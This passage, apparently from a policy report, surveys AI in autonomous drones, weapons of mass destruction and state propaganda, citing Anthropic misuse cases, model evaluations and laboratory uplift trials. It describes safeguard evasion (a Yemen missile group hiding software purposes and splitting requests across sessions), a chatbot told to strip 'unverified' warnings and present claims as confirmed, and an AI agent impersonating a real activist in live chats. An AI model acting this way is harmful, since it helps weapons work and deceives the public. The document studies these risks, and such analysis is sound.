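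The ratio leaves out the value of the drone's target. Spending $250,000 to save a $50 million radar is sensible while interceptors last. Over a long war, though, a country that pays 12 times as much as its enemy for each exchange will struggle unless it is far richer.

### What armies use and what they have announced

Some weapons in Ukraine use automated final guidance, but the evidence that they also select their own targets is weaker. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who believe that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases but are not widely deployed. The activists want a treaty, which gives them a reason to stress such cases, and armies have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what their weapons can do. Outsiders have trouble checking, because video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program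 chose the target.

Russia may have gone further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency could examine wreckage, but this is one side's account of its enemy's weapon, and capable hardware does not show how well the drone's software works in combat.

China and the United States have both demonstrated drone swarms. In a test the Pentagon announced in January 2017, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones, which adjusted their formation together. Later that year, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew a swarm of 119 drones. These tests showed that this coordination was possible, but the drones faced no jamming, gunfire or deception.

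The main American effort, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still being planned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command should reach initial operations by October 1, 2027, and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange". Creating a new command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

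### Three weapons projects that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes weapons work at an earlier stage, before a military would display it publicly. The people in all of its weapons-software cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware.

In mid-May 2026, a small Russian team, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of first-person-view (FPV) attack drones. Anthropic found that the design gave the drones a shared memory and a way to keep coordinating after losses. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The model could choose targets, including people, and order detonation without anyone's approval, which would make the system an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

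The team trained its target-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, labeling what appeared in it as "enemy" or "friendly". This is a crude distinction for a weapon that can attack people. Both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles and capture equipment from each other. Civilians and soldiers trying to surrender fit neither label.

The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report that it had flown. The team said it had money from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a company or government looking for weapons programmes could easily overlook a team like this.

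A group in northern Yemen got as far as firing a weapon. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding the purpose of the software and spreading the work over many sessions.

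The rocket test appears to have failed, since the group came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. The failure suggests software was not the only obstacle, though a team that can diagnose a failed launch in hours may need fewer launches to succeed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

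The China-based operator who used Claude as a hostile reviewer was trying to sell an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic believes the intended customer was the Chinese navy. The proposal included a specification for the system's fire control, the logic that aims and times its response to an incoming torpedo. If a Chinese defence manufacturer approved the proposal, the project would move on to certification and operational testing. Claude also helped write parts of the software and a plan for testing it.

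This system would be defensive, and the case includes no evidence that it works. But American submarines rely on torpedoes to threaten surface ships, so a Chinese fleet that could reliably stop torpedoes would be harder to deter.

### Testing models as weapons engineers

To find out how much of this work models can do alone, Anthropic asked five of them to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. In the main test, the drone started a few hundred metres from a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first camera image. The model's program had to follow the vehicle and fly into it. After each launch, the model could study the results and change its code. Each model had 12 launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings.

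| Model | Parked, highly visible car | Car moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages count every launch, including early ones made while the model was still fixing its program. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83%, so the finished programs may hit more often than the table shows.

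Small changes to the scene greatly reduced success rates. Opus 5's success rate against a moving car fell from 47% to 30% when the testers added roadside clutter and made the car vary its speed. When they also painted the car a dull colour, the rate fell to 8%, and the other models never hit the car. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that used camouflage, took evasive action or had decoys around it, all of which are measures soldiers take when they expect drones.

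Opus 5 beat the Mythos models partly by working more carefully. It changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview, and built its own small physics model to test ideas before using up a launch.

In another test, the drone had to drop weights on a target. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly all of them within five metres of a stationary target. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did so on 83% of flights, and on 53% when the target moved slowly. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, and the other models rarely or never did.

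Interfering with satellite navigation was a better defence. When the signal dropped out near the destination, Opus 5 typically ended up 15 to 20 metres from it and Kimi K3 more than 100. A gradually drifting false signal misled every model. Armies already jam and fake these signals in Ukraine, and the results suggest that this would also stop many weapons with AI-written software.

The simulation's simple graphics were easier for the software to handle than a real landscape would be, but they also made it easier to hide a vehicle. Real drones often have better cameras, or a separate device that keeps track of the target, which would remove the main cause of failure in the hard settings. The models also worked without the internet or a human partner, so Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum. That may be right about the software, but the simulation did not include hardware faults such as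 loose wires or bad motors. The Yemen group had also run flight simulations before its rocket test went wrong.

The tests do not measure how much more people can do with these models than without them, and Ukraine's engineers solved the final-guidance problem before the models existed. Small groups that have drones but no engineers, including terrorists, could gain the most, though they would still need explosives, parts and somewhere to practise.

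### Precision and the threshold for war

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons can make force more precise. The United States made this case to a UN expert group in 2018, in a paper on their humanitarian benefits. A weapon that recognises an artillery piece can destroy it without shelling the village around it. Software does not panic or take revenge, and it can call off an attack at the last moment if a civilian appears.

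Critics answer that cheap weapons without crews make it easier to start a war. A president who has to send pilots must consider that some may die or be captured, and that voters will ask why. Sending drones removes much of that restraint. The United States faces the same risk from adversaries, who could probe American bases while losing little themselves and hope that Washington would not retaliate if only machines were damaged.

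Both sides can be right, because autonomous weapons could make each strike more precise while also lowering the threshold for launching one. If they halved the civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Remotely piloted drones are a partial precedent. The United States used them for years in places such as Pakistan and Somalia, where it was reluctant to send ground troops, but nobody can say how many of the targets it struck there it would have left alone without drones.

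The case for precision also depends on the software choosing the right target. Anthropic's tests measured whether a drone could hit a target somebody had already marked, and provide little evidence of how often a weapon would pick the wrong one. The Pentagon's directive lists many ways such a weapon could fail, including coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking. A software error could repeat across a whole swarm before anyone noticed, whereas a human pilot's mistake usually affects one strike.

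It is also unclear who should be held responsible if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander may not have known which target the weapon would select, and the programmer may not have anticipated the situation. The records of target selection proposed by the Senate committee would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible.

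### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The treaty's 2021 review conference ended without progress, and The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked moves towards binding rules.

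An expert group then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its mandate did not specify the type of agreement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text, including 66 members of the convention. Those 66 are just over half the membership, enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

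Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the November review conference in Geneva start negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers such as the European Union and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

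The talks ended early on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. The decision does not mention legally binding rules, which the UN secretary-general had wanted countries to start negotiating by the end of 2026. The head of the UN's disarmament office called the decision a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

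Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Such a treaty could discourage sales and put political pressure on governments that stay out, but it would bind only the countries that join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. For now, their autonomous weapons are limited mainly by rules they set themselves.

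## AI and the design of weapons of mass destruction

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but nearly all of them have joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons and limit the spread of nuclear ones. These treaties have been easier to uphold because the weapons are hard to make. AI could reduce that difficulty by teaching untrained people to make known weapons, or by helping government scientists invent new ones. In computer-based tests, AI models have greatly improved novices' answers to biology problems. The largest trial in a real laboratory found much less benefit, though it used models from mid-2025.

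### From intent to delivery

A weapons effort has roughly five stages. Someone has to want the weapon (intent), work out what to make (design), get the materials and equipment (acquisition), make enough of it (production) and get it to the target (delivery). AI can help most with design, which depends largely on information. It can also search for suppliers, plan experiments and write software, but people still have to do the physical work or have machines that can do it.

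| Stage | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Mostly states that want to deter enemies | States and a few terrorist groups | States and a few terrorist groups, though contagion could harm the attacker too |
| Design | Basic principles are public; AI could speed up calculations | AI can propose toxic molecules, but most are untested | AI can explain known agents and help design proteins |
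| Acquisition | Nuclear material is the main bottleneck | Governments control key ingredients | Suppliers can screen orders for DNA |
| Production | Needs large, specialised plants | Workers may poison themselves | Needs hands-on laboratory skill |
| Delivery | AI can help write missile software | An attacker needs enough of the agent to reach people | Hard to predict or control |

Suppose an untrained group has a 50 percent chance of getting the design right and a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each of the next three stages. If the stages are independent, its overall chance of success is one in 2,000. Perfect design advice would double that to one in 1,000. An assistant that raised the chance of success at every stage by a fifth, for example from 10 to 12 percent, would also roughly double it. Help with practical problems can therefore matter as much as perfect design advice.

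The danger also depends on whom AI helps. If it helps novices make known weapons, more people could do harm, which is what RAND's Jim Mitre meant by "empowered nonexperts". If it helps a state programme create a new weapon, the number of dangerous actors stays the same, but there may be no vaccine, treatment or detector for it. Some developers assess these risks separately. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a proposed test of how models handle risky biology questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not cross the company's threshold for helping experts pursue new ones.

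### Nuclear weapons

The basic principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. A language model might have saved them months of reading, but a real bomb would also have needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

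Enriching uranium takes large plants, which inspectors and satellites can find and an enemy can bomb. Before the 2026 war with Iran, the U.S. Intelligence Community believed that Tehran intended to try to recover from the 2025 devastation of its nuclear sites. During the war, international inspectors confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. A terrorist group could not build such a plant in secret, so it would have to steal or buy enriched uranium.

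States that already have nuclear material could gain more from AI than those that lack it. Their scientists could use it to write simulation software and analyse old test data, and their engineers could use it to develop missiles. The agencies expect China, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia to keep developing delivery systems with greater range and accuracy, but they do not mention nuclear weapons in their general remark about AI and weapons design. Little public evidence shows how much AI contributes to nuclear design, because the relevant data and software are secret.

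### Chemical weapons

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which scientists redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, some known and others new.

Turning a list of candidates into a weapon would still be difficult. The model's predictions may be wrong, and a chemist would have to find a way to make each substance, test it and keep it stable. Governments restrict trade in important ingredients for known chemical weapons, and making the agents is dangerous. AI systems have planned ordinary chemical reactions and carried them out on laboratory robots, so some of this work may become easier for people who have the robots and the ingredients.

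States with trained chemists have already overcome most of these obstacles. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Russia's intelligence services have used a nerve agent in two assassination attempts since 2018, and that its military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. It judges that China probably has chemical and biological capabilities that threaten American and allied forces as well as civilians. North Korea maintains chemical weapons and might use them in a conflict or a covert attack. Before the 2026 war, Iran was not complying with the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

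The agencies say that states with chemical and biological programmes are developing ways to make attacks harder to detect, treat or trace, but the agencies do not link this work to AI. These states might want a model that proposes substances existing detectors and treatments do not cover. They do not need a chatbot to explain known agents.

### Biological weapons

Living agents reproduce, so a biological weapon does not necessarily require a large factory or a rare material. Lack of skill is therefore a larger part of what stops an attacker, and AI can plausibly supply some of that skill. A contagious agent could also spread far beyond the place of the attack. Partly for these reasons, AI companies worry more about biological weapons than about most other kinds.

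Contagion also makes a weapon less useful to many attackers, because a disease that spreads easily could reach their own country. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, most states with chemical or biological programmes developed their weapons for limited purposes such as targeted killings and special military operations. Some have pursued or expanded larger capabilities for battlefield use in recent years. The agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia can probably still produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. All three have pursued agents that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases, and North Korea is still pursuing them.

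A state that wants a biological weapon can hire specialists and give them years to practise. The Soviet Union's programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought their work was basic science or defence, as Anthropic points out in its 2026 misuse report. A modern programme could similarly divide its work among scientists who ask an AI model innocent questions and do not know what the answers are for.

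### Chatbots and biological design tools

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude learns mainly from text and answers in ordinary language. It can explain a scientific paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts the effects of changing a sequence or proposes new ones. Novices would probably gain more from a chatbot because, unlike specialists at a state laboratory, they may not know what to ask a design tool or how to judge its output.

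AI design tools have advanced quickly. Researchers used the models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. However, Chan and colleagues found no published study in which experiments confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI. To cause a pandemic, a virus needs several properties at once, including the ability to spread between people and evade their immune defences, and a design that looks new on a computer may have none of them.

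The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to distinguish. AI agents can operate design tools for their users, and Claude has independently designed proteins that attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Someone with modest training may soon be able to describe a goal in plain language and let the agent choose the tool, but they would still need a laboratory to test whether the result worked.

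Controlling the tools would be difficult because many are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Most of these tools are meant for medicine and basic research, and the abilities that could make them dangerous also help scientists design vaccines.

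### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it in 2025, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The scores were low partly because respondents had to identify every correct statement in a list. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

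The result shows that models can provide more than published theory, but a good answer to an expert's question may not help a novice. The experts who wrote the questions had already worked out which details mattered, while a beginner looking at a failed experiment may describe the wrong ones.

Two early studies tested whether AI helped people plan an attack. OpenAI compared 100 participants with and without GPT-4 and found at most a small improvement, which was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, teams with a language model produced plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. Both studies used models now several generations old.

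### Two trials of novices

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

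Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts' short time limit may partly explain this. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so many participants were probably ignoring good advice or asking poor questions. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information out of the models despite the safeguards.

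*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company Active Site, tested how much AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

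The AI group started with access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI models including o3. It gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end of the study. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
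| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference in the table was statistically significant. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest decrease in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

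So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, almost three times the actual rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching a procedure taught them things that written advice did not.

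### Why AI did not help more in the laboratory

One explanation is that novices lacked hands-on skill. Another is that many used the wrong materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, later examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for a task that began with choosing the right materials and method. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used them.

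In their last attempt, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. Those 29 may have been more capable in other ways, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else to 41%. Still, part of the failure came from choosing the wrong materials or method, a kind of problem AI should be able to solve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

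OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 Astra models, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and its Fable models, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with any of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks, such as interpreting raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses.

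Experimental judgement remains harder for AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained scientist may know which hint to give, so these agents could be more useful to a state programme than to a novice.

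### Was information ever the main obstacle?

Sceptics point out that instructions have long been available, yet attacks have remained rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare, but its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than such a weapon might have killed, and its biological attacks failed. They argue that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn from experience and find hard to put into words, and that a model trained on text would have trouble teaching it.

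Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which many students and amateurs already have.

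The Active Site trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only about one participant in 17 completed all three core tasks, even though the trial provided a laboratory and materials and participants did not have to hide their work. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined group could keep trying for years.

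Newer models could weaken the sceptics' argument most by helping with troubleshooting. Unlike a book, a model can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and answer follow-up questions. If its answers are reliable, a novice may no longer need years of experience to diagnose every unfamiliar failure. The troubleshooting scores and the corrected mistakes make this plausible, though they come partly from the same small community. SecureBio researchers took part in the computer trial, the reanalysis and the reply to the sceptics. A new laboratory trial by another group would be stronger evidence.

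Chan and colleagues expect AI to give lone actors mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that help with their members' skills and equipment. Even a small improvement to a well-equipped state programme could have large consequences.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Trials show what people can do with AI, but not who is trying to use it for dangerous work. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The company wrote of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

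- In the first case, Claude's biological classifier blocked requests to help write a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and its developers sent blocked questions to a competitor's model.
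- In the second, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards confined this work to its weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis, study planning and writing.
- In the third, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system, and proposed to study a change that weakens the virus.
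- In the fourth, a researcher compiled a catalogue of animal venoms and built software to modify their components. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines.
- In the fifth, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

All five had plausible medical or scientific purposes. Research on what makes a virus more dangerous can help health authorities spot a natural threat early, but a weapons programme could also use the findings. The concealment is also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not offer its models in the regions concerned, so researchers there have to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless work. Hiding a toxin's identity in a progress report is more suspicious, but a scientist might have commercial or security reasons for it.

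Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude, but they show that researchers connected to such states want American models enough to evade the restrictions repeatedly. The operator of the platform in the first case, for example, regained access within days of being banned.

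The cases are much closer to a state using AI to design weapons than to a novice doing so. The people involved were working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories, and AI saved them time on tasks they could probably have done themselves. In the third case, for example, Claude wrote the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, but the customer's laboratory would still have had to win the grant and do the experiments.

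### What DNA screening can stop

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. This screening catches people when they try to turn a digital design into physical DNA, whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

Screening DNA orders protects only if suppliers do it well. *AI Bioweapons* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening could fail even if most companies do it properly.

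AI also makes screening technically harder, because systems that look for similarity to known threats may miss a new sequence that has the same harmful function but looks different. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents already outperform the typical human expert in tests of evading screening. Suppliers could respond by predicting what a sequence does, which would require AI tools of their own.

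Even perfect DNA screening would not block every route to a weapon. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines, and a state can run its own suppliers. Some researchers already have the organism, as the bird flu researcher's group probably did. Screening also does nothing to stop most chemical weapons or any nuclear ones.

### What restricted access can stop

AI companies can refuse dangerous questions, monitor accounts and limit their strongest biological capabilities to approved users. In Anthropic's cases, these measures kept the bird flu research away from its better models. They are most likely to stop a novice who asks openly for help with a known weapon, but an expert can disguise a project by splitting it into parts, as the missile group in Yemen did.

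Anthropic's classifier did little to impede the toxin and venom projects because it was designed to keep novices from making known catastrophic weapons. A stricter classifier would also have obstructed research on medicines, so Anthropic argues that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only through programmes that verify users and their institutions. Such a programme can exclude anonymous buyers, but not an approved scientist who misuses the access or works for a secret weapons programme.

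Open-weight models are harder to restrict. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those refusals may deter casual misuse. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes users can make, so developers should test what a model could do after someone deliberately alters it.

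AISI's tests suggested that leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not protect a model for long. Evo 2's developers tried to exclude viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. This took data and expertise that a state laboratory would have but a novice might not.

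## State propaganda and election interference

AI can do more of the work in a propaganda campaign than in building a biological or nuclear weapon, because propaganda requires no laboratory or rare materials. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a population believes or does. Russia, China and Iran have all run such operations against Americans. AI has made it much cheaper to write articles, make fake videos and manage fake accounts, but the operators still have to get people to notice the material and trust its source. Nobody has shown that a foreign operation using AI changed the result of a US election.

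### Views, voting information and voting systems

A foreign government can try to change voters' views, for example with a fake video that accuses a candidate of a crime. It can also try to mislead them about how to vote, for example with a message that gives the wrong election date, which could keep people from voting. A third option is to tamper with the voting system by breaking into voter rolls, counting equipment or the systems that report results. US intelligence agencies usually reserve the word "interference" for attacks on the voting system and call the broader activity "influence", although many news reports use the two words interchangeably.

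Some fakes fall between these types. Before the 2024 election, a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 posted a fake video of someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump. The video affected no real ballots, but people who believed it might have stopped trusting the count.

Chatbots can also mislead voters without any foreign involvement. In August 2024, election officials from five states complained that Grok, the social network X's chatbot, had wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. Such an answer can do as much damage as a foreign hoax, but unless somebody planted false information to cause it, it is a product fault that the developer can correct without looking for an adversary.

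### What AI makes cheaper

The case of the French advertising agency LKM Company shows how cheap content has become to produce. Anthropic found that the agency had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. The targets included the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The agency's software rewrote real news stories, sometimes in opposite political directions for different audiences, and put invented journalists' names on them.

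Propagandists can use AI to publish more without becoming less persuasive. In 2025, researchers at Clemson University studied a website with ties to Russia that had started using AI. It published more articles on a wider range of subjects than before, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

AI can also help run fake accounts. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The software made each account look active for a while before using it for politics, and regularly changed internet addresses to avoid detection. One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account, which is a good reason to distrust view counts as a measure of audience.

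The same platform chose audiences by combining census data with millions of voter records and looking for divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. Sorting the data used to require a team of analysts. But targeting voters by district and religion does not ensure that they read the messages, and experiments have found that personalising an argument adds little to its effect.

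Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The company rated each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to six. The ratings show how poorly output predicts reach:

| Operation | Output | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political marketer | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | 2 |
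| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans and posts in six languages | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio and Telegram content | 4 |

The Russian operation spread furthest because it had a radio station, which the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017. The thousands of LKM articles had no comparable way to reach people. Anthropic stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience, so their ratings may understate what they would have achieved. The scale also measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believed it.

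Trust is probably the hardest thing for an influence operation to create, but an operator can sometimes exploit the trust people already have in someone else. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know the account was AI-assisted. A hostile state could use the same method on the contacts of an American community leader, but it would first have to take over or convincingly copy the leader's account.

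### Russian state media and Storm-1516

Russia's state media already have audiences, so AI helps them mainly by saving labour. Anthropic banned four accounts that had used Claude as a news desk for outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The former editor also helped spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Several outlets repeated the same story, so each seemed to confirm the others.

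A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service and supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel with similar material. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster produced captions, headlines and voiceover scripts from newswires and from statements by Russia's foreign intelligence service and defence ministry. At least one of these items aired. In one of the state media cases, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

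Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. One Telegram post that it matched to Claude's text had about 2,000 views, which is tiny for a national election. The campaign may have moved some votes, but Sandu's party kept its majority, so it did not bring about the defeat Moscow presumably wanted.

Storm-1516 works covertly and has targeted Americans directly. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced the spread of one of its stories, a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. On October 20, 2026, an X account with few followers posted two fake videos. A network of 15 accounts that a researcher identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then sent those posts to politicians and journalists.

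One video received roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea. The account that first posted the videos had few followers, so this one probably owed much of its audience to the larger accounts that shared it. X suspended the original account and one of the larger ones by the following night. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks Storm-1516, says that Russian operatives increasingly pay influencers, who know their followers and how to give them a message they want to hear. AI probably helped make the videos, since the operation often films real actors and swaps their faces. AI can make such videos cheaply, but the operatives still have to find or pay someone with a following to spread them.

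Other videos that autumn used the identities of people voters might trust. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes deepfakes of celebrities urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates misused the names and photographs of real people. But two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said a classified report showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

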